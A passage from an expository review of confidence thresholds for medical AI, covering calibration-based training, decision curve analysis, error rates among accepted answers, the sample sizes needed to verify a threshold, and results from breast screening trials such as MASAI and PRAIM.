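It is safer to have separate software compare the model's confidence with the threshold. Developers can then train the model to state its confidence accurately and let each user choose a threshold. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this by averaging the reward over all thresholds. The idea is easiest to see with Terven and colleagues' version of the score, in which a right answer earns $1-t$ and a wrong one loses $t$, for an expected score of $p-t$. If the model states confidence $s$ and the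 software shows the answer whenever $s$ is above $t$, the average over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is

$$\int_0^s (p-t)\,dt = ps - \frac{s^2}{2}$$

This is highest when $s = p$, so a model maximises its expected reward by stating its true chance of being right.

### Comparing models across thresholds

A hospital choosing between two models may not know which threshold its doctors will use. In 2006, Vickers and Elkin, in *Decision curve analysis*, introduced a way to compare models across a range of thresholds. For each threshold $t$, it counts the true positives (sick people flagged) and false positives (healthy people flagged) among $n$ patients and calculates the net benefit:

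$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{n} - \frac{\text{false positives}}{n} \times \frac{t}{1-t}$$

Here the threshold determines both which patients a model flags and how much each false positive counts against a true positive. At a 10% threshold, a false positive counts one ninth as much as a true positive, because someone who acts at a 10% risk accepts nine needless interventions for each useful one.

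Vickers and colleagues give the example of men whose blood test suggests prostate cancer, 10% of whom have a dangerous form. A second test detects 40% of these dangerous cancers and gives a false positive for 10% of the other men. The table compares the net benefit per 100 men of biopsying everyone with that of biopsying only men who are positive on the second test. Doing no biopsies always has a net benefit of 0.

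| Threshold | Biopsy everyone | Biopsy only after a positive test |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.3 | 3.5 |
| 10% | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| 20% | −12.5 | 1.8 |

A score of 3.0 is as good as finding three dangerous cancers per 100 men with no needless biopsies. Using the test becomes better than giving every man a biopsy at a threshold of about 7%. A man who would want a biopsy at a lower risk than that should have one whatever the test result. A decision curve plots these scores against the threshold, with one line for each strategy. If one model's line is highest at every threshold that reasonable people might choose, they can agree to use that model even if they disagree about the threshold.

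Net benefit also penalises miscalibration, which the AUROC does not measure. If a model's predicted risks were all divided by ten, its AUROC would stay the same, but a man with a 40% risk would see 4% and probably refuse a biopsy. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) recommends reporting a measure such as net benefit alongside the AUROC and a calibration plot.

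A good decision curve does not guarantee that acting on the model will help. *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model* describes a model that predicts which neurological intensive-care patients will die in hospital. Its decision curve suggested a benefit, but nearly 70% of the patients it classed as high-risk survived. These false positives would do little harm if doctors responded by monitoring the patients more closely, but they could be fatal if doctors withdrew treatment. The researchers therefore warn against using the threshold to limit treatment.

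### Disputed harms and uncertain probabilities

Experts can weigh the same harms differently. In 2013, American heart associations lowered the risk at which they recommended preventive treatment for cardiovascular disease. Another US body later set a higher threshold, and Wynants and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that even this was too low. Patients also differ. Vickers and colleagues contrast a father of school-age children, who might want any lethal cancer found early, with a man who dreads invasive procedures. Doctors' judgements also tend to differ from those of patients, and Wynants and colleagues think the patients' views ultimately matter more.

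These disagreements are a good reason to show doctors and patients the probability itself, as well as whether it passes a threshold. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* (Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues, 2024) suggests using the probability to work out how the harms would have to compare for treatment to be worthwhile. In one example, a healthy woman with bacteria in her urine but no symptoms has about a 6% chance of developing symptoms. Antibiotics would be worthwhile only if failing to treat her were at least about 16 times as bad as treating her needlessly. A doctor who can't put a number on either harm can still judge that the ratio is probably lower, and hold off on antibiotics.

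The method is less helpful when the ratio is close to the limit, and it can't be used when software has to act without asking anyone. Someone then has to choose a threshold in advance, and a round number is an easy choice. Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025), in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, looked for the effects of such choices in hospital records. In recent intensive-care data, the risk of death rose with creatinine, a sign of kidney trouble, but only up to 3.5 mg/dL, a cut-off in common severity scores. Above that, the risk fell, probably because the sickest patients got more aggressive treatment. Some patients below the cut-off might also have benefited from that treatment, although records alone can't prove this. A rule that sends every case below 90% confidence to a doctor could create a similar gap in care between patients at 89%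 and 91%.

All these formulas also assume that the probabilities are right. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and the losses can be large. In the earlier example, if answers shown at 98% were right only 90% of the time, leaving one unchecked would have an expected cost of 5, compared with 1 for a perfect review.

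How well AI models meet this assumption has to be tested, but a clinic needs accurate probabilities mainly around its own threshold. *Classification with Rejection* points out that the rule depends only on which side of the threshold the true probability falls. If the threshold is 80%, it doesn't matter whether an answer's chance of being right is 88% or 96%. Checking accuracy near a high threshold still takes a lot of data. To confirm to within a percentage point that answers shown at 98% are right 98% of the time, a clinic would have to check about 750 of them.

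## Tests of whether a model's confidence can support a threshold

A clinic can test whether a model's confidence is accurate enough near a threshold. If the clinic accepts answers with at least 95% confidence, those answers have to be right about as often as their confidence implies. The model also has to give correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones, or the answers that pass will be hardly safer than the rest. Both properties have to hold for new patients, with a new camera and after the next software update.

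A low average calibration error does not guarantee that a model's confidence can support a threshold. In *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026), a single rescaling of the scores removed most of the calibration error of two overconfident open models, but withholding their least confident answers helped substantially only with the more accurate model.

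### Error rate against share of cases answered

A more useful test is to rank the answers by confidence and measure how the error rate changes as the AI answers fewer cases. In an invented example, a well-calibrated AI makes 130 errors if it answers all 1,000 cases.

| Lowest confidence accepted | Cases answered | Errors among them | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 1,000 | 130 | 13.0% |
| 70% | 900 | 80 | 8.9% |
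| 85% | 700 | 30 | 4.3% |
| 95% | 500 | 10 | 2.0% |

A clinic that tolerates a 5% error rate could leave 70% of its cases to this AI. A clinic that tolerates only 1% would need a confidence threshold above 95%, and possibly no threshold would be high enough. If the AI's confidence did not discriminate between correct and incorrect answers, the error rate would stay at about 13% however few cases the AI answered.

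The shape of this curve depends only on how confidence ranks the answers, while calibration determines which displayed confidence value corresponds to each point on it. The curve leaves out what happens to the referred cases. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians who learned that a model had abstained missed more diagnoses than clinicians with no model.

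On easy tasks, some models make far fewer errors when only their most confident answers are counted. In *Zero-shot evaluation of open vision-language models as System 1 decision models* (2026), Qwen3.8-27B had a 4.6% error rate when labelling findings in chest CT reports, but only 0.7% on the half of the cases where it was most confident. On one of the image tasks, no model's top answer was more accurate than chance.

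*Jev in Medicine* (Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho, 2026) reports a harder test of GPT-6 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, and Jev, a model that writes no text and only assigns probabilities to the options it receives. GPT-6 Sol stated its probabilities in its response. The table shows the results at a 90% threshold.

| Questions | Model | Errors, all answers | Answers accepted | Errors, accepted answers |
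|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical examination | GPT-6 Sol | 17.3% | 93.2% | 14.1% |
| Medical examination | Jev | 25.2% | 52.9% | 6.6% |
| Research abstracts | GPT-6 Sol | 21.8% | 74.2% | 14.0% |
| Research abstracts | Jev | 21.6% | 76.8% | 12.2% |
| Difficult diagnoses | GPT-6 Sol | 17.6% | 71.1% | 8.9% |
| Difficult diagnoses | Jev | 40.2% | 17.3% | 24.1% |

A reader would expect at most 10% errors among answers at 90% confidence or more, but four of the six rows exceed that.

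Jev looks much safer than GPT-6 Sol on the examination questions mostly because GPT-6 Sol gave nearly all its answers a confidence above 90%. When a higher threshold accepted 52.8% of GPT-6 Sol's answers, 94.2% of the accepted answers were correct, about the same as for Jev at similar coverage. A clinic with local data could therefore solve this problem by raising the threshold. It couldn't do that for Jev on the difficult diagnoses, where Jev's AUROC was only 0.645. Raising the threshold from 80% to 90% halved the share of answers accepted but increased their accuracy only from 74.5% to 75.9%.

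Lowering GPT-6 Sol's threshold to 80% on the examination questions would have been a bad idea, because only 41.1% of its answers with confidence between 80% and 90% were right. Many of the questions were unusual, though. For 277 of the 1,373, the right choice was "none of the above" or "I don't know", and 100 questions were about an organ that doesn't exist. The published rates imply that about 178 of GPT-6 Sol's 237 errors came from those 277 questions. On ordinary questions it was right 94.6% of the time. Clinics will also see cases where none of the available labels is right, and a threshold can't catch them if the model's confidence stays high.

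### Nearly constant confidence on skin photographs

A threshold is useless if the confidence hardly varies. Dolphin and Knowles (2026), in *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images*, found this problem in the general-purpose models GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. They tested the models on 318 cases from a public collection of photographs that people had taken of their own skin. Three dermatologists had reviewed each case and given up to three diagnoses, each with a confidence rating from 1 to 5, and the models did the same.

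By the strictest measure, the best model, Gemini, was about as good at diagnosis as a dermatologist. In the 78 cases where Dolphin and Knowles could reconstruct which dermatologist had given which diagnoses, they set each dermatologist aside in turn and compared that person's diagnoses, and each model's, with those of the other two. Gemini's first diagnosis matched the top consensus diagnosis of the other two 29.1% of the time, compared with 28.6% for the dermatologist's. The rates were 21.8% for Claude and 17.1% for GPT-4o mini, though Claude's would probably have been about five points higher if all its diagnoses had fitted the collection's list of conditions. By looser measures, the dermatologists did better than all three models.

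The models' confidence was much less useful. On the 318 cases, their average confidence in the first diagnosis was between 4.1 and 4.2 out of 5, with a standard deviation of only 0.3 to 0.5. It was also almost unrelated to the dermatologists' confidence on the same case, with correlations of 0.05 for GPT-4o mini, 0.08 for Gemini and 0.18 for Claude. A referral threshold based on the models' confidence would therefore miss many of the cases that the dermatologists found hard.

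Setting a threshold would also be difficult. If every rating were a 4 or a 5, an average of 4.15 would mean that 85% were 4s. A threshold of 4 would then lead to no referrals, and a threshold of 5 would lead to referrals for 85% of patients. Even a 5 was weak evidence that a diagnosis was right. At least one of the three dermatologists had listed the same condition for 67% of Gemini's diagnoses rated 5 and 47% of GPT-4o mini's.

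Higher ratings did go with more agreement, but that comparison included the models' second and third diagnoses, which are less likely to be right than the first and which the models presumably rate lower. The pattern could therefore appear even if the ratings did not distinguish easy cases from hard ones.

Dolphin and Knowles advise clinics not to rely on confidence thresholds with these models. Their evidence is partly indirect, because the model doesn't always get wrong the cases that dermatologists find hard. A more direct test would check whether the model was more confident in its first diagnosis when that diagnosis was right. Their advice still seems sound for ratings that barely vary. A scale from 0 to 100 might produce more variation, and better models might give more useful ratings on any scale. Dolphin and Knowles left out the most expensive models because of cost, and GPT-4o mini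 dates from 2024.

### Training a model to state better confidence

Developers can also train the model to use the scale properly. Senoglu and colleagues did this for two small open models that answer multiple-choice questions about medical images, MedGemma-4B and Qwen2-VL-7B. Their method has four main steps:

1. Make four versions of each training question by combining the real image or a black one with the original answer options or a reshuffled set with new wrong options.
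2. Have the model answer each version ten times. If it is right seven times, the target confidence for that version is 70%.
3. Train the model to state confidence close to the target, with a penalty for straying far from 50% without good evidence.
4. Also train it to change its confidence between versions by as much as its accuracy changes. If accuracy falls from 70% to 30% when the image goes black, confidence should fall by 40 points.

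A further penalty keeps the model's answers close to what they were before training. A model can often guess an answer from the wording alone, and training with the black images should make it less confident when the image adds nothing.

Averaged over three sets of questions, calibration error fell from 0.416 to 0.155 for MedGemma and from 0.558 to 0.169 for Qwen. Average AUROC rose from 0.549 to 0.693 for MedGemma and from 0.528 to 0.691 for Qwen, but the improvement in discrimination varied widely between sets. MedGemma's AUROC rose from 0.628 to 0.926 on new questions from the collection used in training, from 0.533 to 0.640 on another set, and only from 0.486 to 0.514 on the hardest set.

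Senoglu and colleagues then simulated an assistant that shows its advice only when its confidence is at least 6 out of 10. On the familiar questions, the trained MedGemma showed 71 right answers and 3 wrong ones per 100 cases and withheld the other 26. Qwen showed 45 right and 3 wrong and withheld 52. On the hardest set, the threshold cut the number of wrong answers shown per 100 cases from 76 to 25 for MedGemma and from 80 to 20 for Qwen.

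MedGemma's AUROC of 0.514 suggests that its right and wrong answers passed the threshold at about the same rate. If so, it would have shown about 8 right answers alongside its 25 wrong ones, and three quarters of its advice would still have been wrong. The training made the model show fewer answers when its accuracy was low, which is valuable, but it didn't make the remaining advice trustworthy.

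Senoglu and colleagues also tested the opposite arrangement, in which the AI handles most cases and refers only those with very low confidence. On the familiar questions, MedGemma referred 10.6% of cases, which included half of its errors. About 11% of the answers it kept were wrong.

### What stated confidence measures

Training might be necessary because stated confidence partly measures something other than correctness. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had eight models answer general-knowledge and academic questions and state their confidence. Each model later saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". Kumaran tested whether stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right.

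The AUROC was higher for predicting the choice than for predicting correctness, by 0.16 on average. Token probabilities showed no reliable difference between the two.

This gap alone doesn't prove much. If a model withheld every answer below some confidence level, its confidence would predict the choice very well even if it were a genuine estimate of correctness. Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could explain. In the four models that answered without written reasoning (Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B), the remainder still predicted the choice, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but didn't predict correctness (0.49). So a threshold on stated confidence partly selects answers that the model tends to keep, whether or not they are right.

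For those four models, token probabilities would be the better basis for a threshold. They separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for stated confidence. The case for token probabilities is weaker for models that reason before they answer, because the probability of the final token captures only part of their uncertainty. Stated confidence discriminated better in four of the seven comparisons using Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3 235B in reasoning mode. None of the questions came from a clinic, so medical results could differ.

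A chatbot's wording can also be too confident when its answer is right. For *Risk of Guideline Overselling and Certainty Inflation in GPT-5 Responses* (2026), Maida, Facciorusso and colleagues wrote a short patient case for each of 59 statements in European guidelines on colorectal disease and asked GPT-5.2 what to do. Three experts judged 54 of the 59 answers (91.5%) consistent with the guidelines, but only 44 (74.6%) were worded with a suitable degree of certainty. For weak recommendations, which leave more room for the doctor's judgement and the patient's wishes, only 5 of 15 answers were suitably worded. A typical fault was writing "should" where the guideline only suggests.

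A referral threshold wouldn't catch this, because the model could be 95% sure that a guideline recommends something, and be right, while overstating the evidence behind the recommendation. When Maida and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to consider the strength of the recommendation and the quality of the evidence, the number of suitably worded answers rose to 56 of 59. The model could evidently distinguish strong recommendations from weak ones but didn't convey the difference unless asked. The exact percentages are uncertain because the experts knew how strong each recommendation was when they judged the wording, and GPT-5.2 answered each case only once with each prompt.

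### Results on the newest models

Newer models are better calibrated on some tasks, but calibration varies so much between tasks that no model has a single level of it. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) asked models to name the author of a text. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) asked them to spot AI-generated faces, and *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) asked them to find made-up content. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had a model estimate its chances of settling open mathematical conjectures in geometric analysis. The table adds the medical results of Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho.

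| Model | Task | Average confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra | Open conjectures | +51 points |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Naming an author | +38 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Finding made-up content | +18 |
| GPT-6 Sol | Finding made-up content | +16 |
| GPT-6 Sol | Medical examination questions | +15 |
| GPT-6 Sol | Difficult diagnoses | +8 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Naming an author | +8 |
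| Gemini 4 Carbon | Naming an author | +6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Spotting artificial faces | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Naming an author | −2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Spotting artificial faces | −6 |

The result on conjectures is extreme partly because of how Khaitan and colleagues chose them. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra selected 100 problems that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling. Selecting problems by the model's own estimates favours those whose chances it has overestimated. A referral threshold has the same effect because it accepts the answers with the highest confidence. This is another reason to measure the error rate above the threshold instead of relying on the average gap.

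The rate of confident errors also differs between models. In the author-naming test, 0.3% of all answers from Claude Fable 5.2 and 0.4% from Claude Opus 5.5 were wrong at 80% confidence or more. The figures were 3.1% for Gemini 4 Carbon, 3.3% for Gemini 4 Argon and 5.1% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. These are shares of all answers, but a clinic would need to know what share of the answers given at 80% confidence or more was wrong.

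The good results don't always hold on other tasks. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models from six laboratories on questions whose evidence was hard to find, and 120 of their 167 wrong answers had a confidence of about 80% or more. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was almost perfectly calibrated on artificial faces, gave nearly all its answers in this test a confidence above 90%. Claude Fable 5's confidence ranged more widely.

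In emergency triage, the worst mistake is to rate a very sick patient as non-urgent. In *ELICITED* (2026), most models were about as confident when they made this mistake as when they were right, or more so, but GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 were less confident. A threshold could therefore catch some of these errors with those two models, but probably few with the others.

### How many cases it takes to verify a threshold

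Even an excellent test result can leave a lot of uncertainty about rare errors. Suppose a clinic checks $n$ answers above its threshold and finds no errors. If the true error rate were $e$, the chance of this would be $(1-e)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-e)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad e \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

It takes about 300 answers without an error to show that the error rate is under 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is under 0.1%. Each error found raises the number of answers needed.

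| Errors found | Upper bound | Answers needed to show under 1% | Answers needed to show under 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 470 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 630 | 6,300 |

Only answers above the threshold count, so if 70% of answers pass it, the clinic needs about 430 cases to get 300 answers it can use. It should also plan for some errors, because a model with a true error rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of getting all 300 right.

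Published tests are often too small to confirm that a model meets a strict error limit. In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026), 15 of the 877 answers that Jev gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong (1.7%). The 95% interval reaches 2.8%, so the test can't show that the error rate is below 2%. Discrimination is also hard to measure when a model is very accurate. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna made so few errors on one set of examination questions that the researchers could not estimate their AUROC.

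The clinic also has to fix its threshold before the final check. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi, 2026) tested ways of setting a threshold on medical image questions, using five open models, including Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-27B. One method chose the lowest threshold that kept errors within 20% on a sample of labelled questions. The error rate on new questions then exceeded 20% in 409 of 778 trials, which is roughly what one would expect, since a threshold that only just meets the target on one sample will often miss it on the next. With a statistical safety margin, the error rate exceeded the limit in 1 of 210 trials. With a fixed threshold of 80%, chosen without any local cases, it did so in 12 of 28.

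The safety margin made strict limits impossible to meet. A threshold with a 20% error limit let through 70% of answers for the strongest combination, InternVL3.5-14B on one set of radiology questions. No threshold passed with a 5% limit for any model, even with up to 2,500 labelled questions. These models answered only 31% to 72% of the questions correctly, so more accurate models should do better.

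The formula also assumes that the cases are independent. Ten photographs of one patient's mole are much closer to one case than to ten. Khanmohammadi and colleagues show that wrongly treating five models' answers to the same question as independent made their method seem to justify accepting 26.9% of answers instead of 6.0%, and the error rate at the resulting threshold exceeded the limit.

### Subgroups, new patients and model updates

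An overall error rate under 1% can hide a much higher rate in a small group. If the error rate is 10% for 5% of patients and 0.5% for the rest, the overall rate is just under 1%. A check of 3,000 answers with no errors would show that the overall rate is below 0.1%. But if only 60 were for patients with dark skin, the error rate for that group could still be almost 5%. Getting 300 answers for a group that makes up 2% of patients takes 15,000 answers in total.

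A test also needs enough cases of the disease itself. If one in 50 moles at a clinic is a melanoma, a sample of 300 moles would include about six. If the AI got all 300 right, its overall error rate would probably be below 1%, but it could still miss up to 39% of melanomas in later use. To show that it misses fewer than 1%, the clinic would need to test it on about 300 melanomas.

Thresholds can make care worse for some groups. *OmniMed-Jev* cites work by Lechuga Lopez and colleagues in which a model's confidence was more miscalibrated for some conditions than for others. The average calibration error looked small, but letting the model abstain harmed patients with under-represented conditions. This could happen if the model is overconfident about a rare condition, because its wrong diagnoses of those patients would pass the threshold, while other patients it would have diagnosed correctly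 would be referred.

Jev's error rate at the same confidence threshold varied widely with the type of case. At 90% confidence or more, it was 1.7% in the comparison of decision models, 6.6% on the examination questions used by Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho, and 24.1% on their difficult diagnoses. Khanmohammadi and colleagues say that a clinic must label new cases and verify its threshold again after a change of scanner or case mix, because the guarantee covers only cases like those in the original check.

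A model update can change the confidence scores even when the patients stay the same. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) had models match anonymous answers to their authors' ages. GPT-4o's average confidence was 86%, but it was right 25% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol, which is about two years newer, had an average confidence of 64% and was right 63% of the time. The newer model is far better calibrated, but a threshold that suited GPT-4o would let through a very different share of the newer model's answers.

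Updates don't always improve calibration. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) scored 15 models by the average squared difference between their confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, at 0.367, although it was newer than the Gemini 2.5 models that beat it. Guessing at random among the four options with 25% confidence each time would have scored 0.188.

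Changing a setting can also affect the error rate. When Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho turned off GPT-6 Sol's reasoning on the difficult diagnoses, the error rate among answers above the 90% confidence threshold rose from 8.9% to 11.6%, and fewer answers passed. A clinic should therefore record the model's version, settings and prompt along with the threshold, and verify the threshold again if any of them changes.

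Checking a model update takes less work than checking a threshold for new patients, because the clinic can run the new version on stored cases whose diagnoses it already knows. These must be cases that neither the developer nor the clinic has used to tune the model or choose the threshold. When the patients or the equipment change, the stored cases no longer represent the new ones, and the clinic has to collect and label more.

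## Thresholds in working medical systems

Some breast screening programmes already use an AI score to decide how much human attention a scan gets. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every mammogram, but screening finds cancer in only about 5 women in 1,000, so most second readings change nothing. Radiologists are also scarce, and programmes want to know which scans need only one reader.

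### One reader or two

The Swedish MASAI trial randomised 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading supported by software called Transpara (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*). Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

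The score ranks mammograms by risk and isn't a probability. The scale is calibrated to put about a tenth of screening mammograms at each level, so the cut-off selects roughly the riskiest tenth. In earlier studies of stored scans, 87–90% of the cancers found at screening had scored 10, which supported this choice. The table covers the first 40,000 or so women in the AI group. The top 1% are those who scored above 9.8 on a finer version of the scale. The team based this second cut-off on the spread of scores among the women screened.

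| Score | Mammograms | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10, outside the top 1% | 2,385 | 72 | 30 |
| 10, in the top 1% | 490 | 136 | 278 |

Even among all the women who scored 10, only 7% had a cancer that the radiologists could find. Under the trial's instructions, radiologists were to recall women in the top 1% for more tests unless the finding was an obvious false positive. They recalled 189 of the 490.

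A rough calculation suggests that the cut-off was sensible, although nobody derived it from the harm of a missed cancer and the cost of a reading, as the referral formula would require. Lång and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or about 9% more. If a second reader finds 9% more cancers at every score, it takes about 160 extra readings to find one more cancer among scans that score 10, and about 11,000 among the rest.

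Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, reported the cancers found and the workload for the whole trial. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, added the interval cancers, which screening missed and which were found before the next round or within two years of a woman's last screening.

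| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings. The main safety concern was that single reading might miss more cancers, so the team had decided in advance to accept at most 20% more interval cancers. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. This result met the trial's limit but didn't show that AI prevents interval cancers.

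The rise in sensitivity, the share of all known cancers that screening found, is hard to interpret. The published rates imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other group, while screening found 338 and 262 cancers respectively. So about two thirds of the rise came from extra cancers found at screening, and the rest from fewer interval cancers. Randomisation should have given the groups similar numbers of cancers, but the AI group had about 65 more known cancers (420 against 355). Some of the difference may be chance. The rest must be cancers that would have surfaced later, which could be a benefit, or that would never have caused trouble, in which case finding them did harm.

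The trial also can't show what the displayed score contributed. Radiologists in the AI group saw the score for every scan, and on those scoring 8 or more they also saw marks on suspicious areas. Lång and colleagues showed the score deliberately, hoping to benefit from automation bias. They expected radiologists to miss fewer cancers when they knew the risk was high, and to recall fewer healthy women when they knew it was low. The false positive rate was the same in both groups in the first analysis, so the score did no obvious harm there. Separating its effect from that of the marks and the single reading would require a group of radiologists who worked under the same rule without seeing the score.

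The same cut-off may also mean something different after a software update. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version used in MASAI with a newer one on Norwegian scans. The newer version gave 93.5% of the cancers found at screening a score of 10, up from 87.1%. The share of interval cancers with that score stayed at about 45%, so more than half of them would still go to a single reader.

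### Confident normals and late alerts

MASAI uses one cut-off to decide how many people read each scan. Decision referral uses two to decide whether the AI or a radiologist judges it. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) tested this approach on stored German mammograms. The model gives each scan a score from 0 to 1. It classes scans below the lower cut-off as normal and those above the upper one as suspicious, and a radiologist decides the rest.

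The team set the cut-offs on one set of scans and tested them on others. In the main version, 97% of cancers scored above the lower cut-off and 98% of normal scans scored below the upper one. The table gives results from two screening sites that supplied no data for developing the model. Each pair of percentages shows the share of cancers above the lower cut-off, then the share of normal scans below the upper one.

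| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity | Scans classed as normal by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | – |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | – |
| Referral, 95% and 99% | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| Referral, 97% and 98% | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Referral, 99% and 95% | 93.3% | 91.0% | 44.5% |

The AI was worse than a radiologist overall but better on scans where its confidence was high, so the middle version outperformed both. The other two rows show that a programme can use the gain to reduce false alarms or to find more cancers.

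The calculation behind these results assumed that radiologists would accept every confident AI verdict. It also included only cancers that screening had found, so a "missed" cancer is one that the other radiologist had caught. Cancers that both radiologists missed were left out, whether or not the AI detected them.

The German PRAIM study then used the design at 12 screening sites, with a later system from the same company, Vara. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for 461,818 women. The company set the cut-offs on older German scans so that the system would tag about 60% of scans as normal and flag about 1.5% as highly suspicious. Radiologists saw the "normal" tag before reading a scan. They saw an alert about a suspicious scan only if they had already called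 it unsuspicious, and could then change their minds. Delaying the alert in this way is close to the judge-advisor design of the laboratory experiments, and the developers chose it to limit automation bias.

Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077. The accepted alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses, about one for every 11 alerts shown. Eisemann and colleagues say that screening would have missed these cancers without the alerts, although the second radiologist might have caught some. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts pointed to cancers.

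The "normal" tags were very reliable by the evidence available at the time. In the AI group, radiologists recalled 1,905 women despite a normal tag, and 20 of them had cancer. But the tag may have made radiologists look less carefully. They spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged scans and 30 seconds on scans with no AI verdict. Among scans that the AI classified as normal, radiologists found cancer in 1 of 7,700 when at least one of the two readers used the AI viewer, and in 1 of 4,300 when neither did. The difference is borderline because there were only 45 such cancers in total, and it may also reflect which scans radiologists chose to read with the AI. It still deserves a follow-up, because if a radiologist misses a cancer on a scan tagged "normal", the tag appears correct until the woman falls ill.

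That freedom to choose is also the study's main weakness. Some radiologists read the scans tagged normal in the AI viewer and then switched to other software for the rest, which left the comparison group with more of the suspicious scans. Before adjustment, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 6.0 without, and recalled 44.5 and 38.4 women per 1,000. The statistical adjustment gave extra weight to pairs of radiologists who used both viewers about equally, and balanced the share of scans tagged normal. After adjustment, the detection rates were 6.7 with AI and 5.7 without, a gain of 17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%), and the recall rates were 37.4 and 38.3. The adjustment seems well chosen, but it more than doubled the gain in detection and turned a clear rise in recalls into a slight fall. A check with a dummy intervention, which should have had no effect, found an effect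 of 0.8%, but the interval ran from about −10% to +12%, so a moderate bias could remain.

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated the results if no radiologist had read the tagged scans. Compared with screening without AI, detection would still have been 16.7% higher, recalls 15% lower and the reading workload 57% smaller. This calculation counts only the cancers that radiologists found among the tagged scans. Before radiologists stopped reading these scans, the people running a screening programme would want to know how many women with tagged scans developed an interval cancer.

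### Learning when to trust the doctor

Decision referral assumes that the doctor should take the cases with mid-range AI scores. CoDoC, a system from Google and DeepMind, instead learns from past cases which range of scores to refer to the doctor. To train it, Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) needed only the AI's score, the doctor's opinion and the true diagnosis for each case (*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*). A hospital could therefore add CoDoC to a commercial AI product without access to the product's inner workings.

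Suppose the AI gives a scan the score $s$, which is low enough that it would answer "no cancer". Handing such scans to doctors catches some cancers but also adds some false alarms. Let $f_1$ and $f_0$ be how common that score is among women with and without cancer, and $c_1$ and $c_0$ the shares of those women whose scans doctors call suspicious. If a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 says how much sensitivity matters compared with specificity, the doctor should decide when

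$$\lambda\, f_1(s)\, c_1(s) > (1-\lambda)\, f_0(s)\, c_0(s)$$

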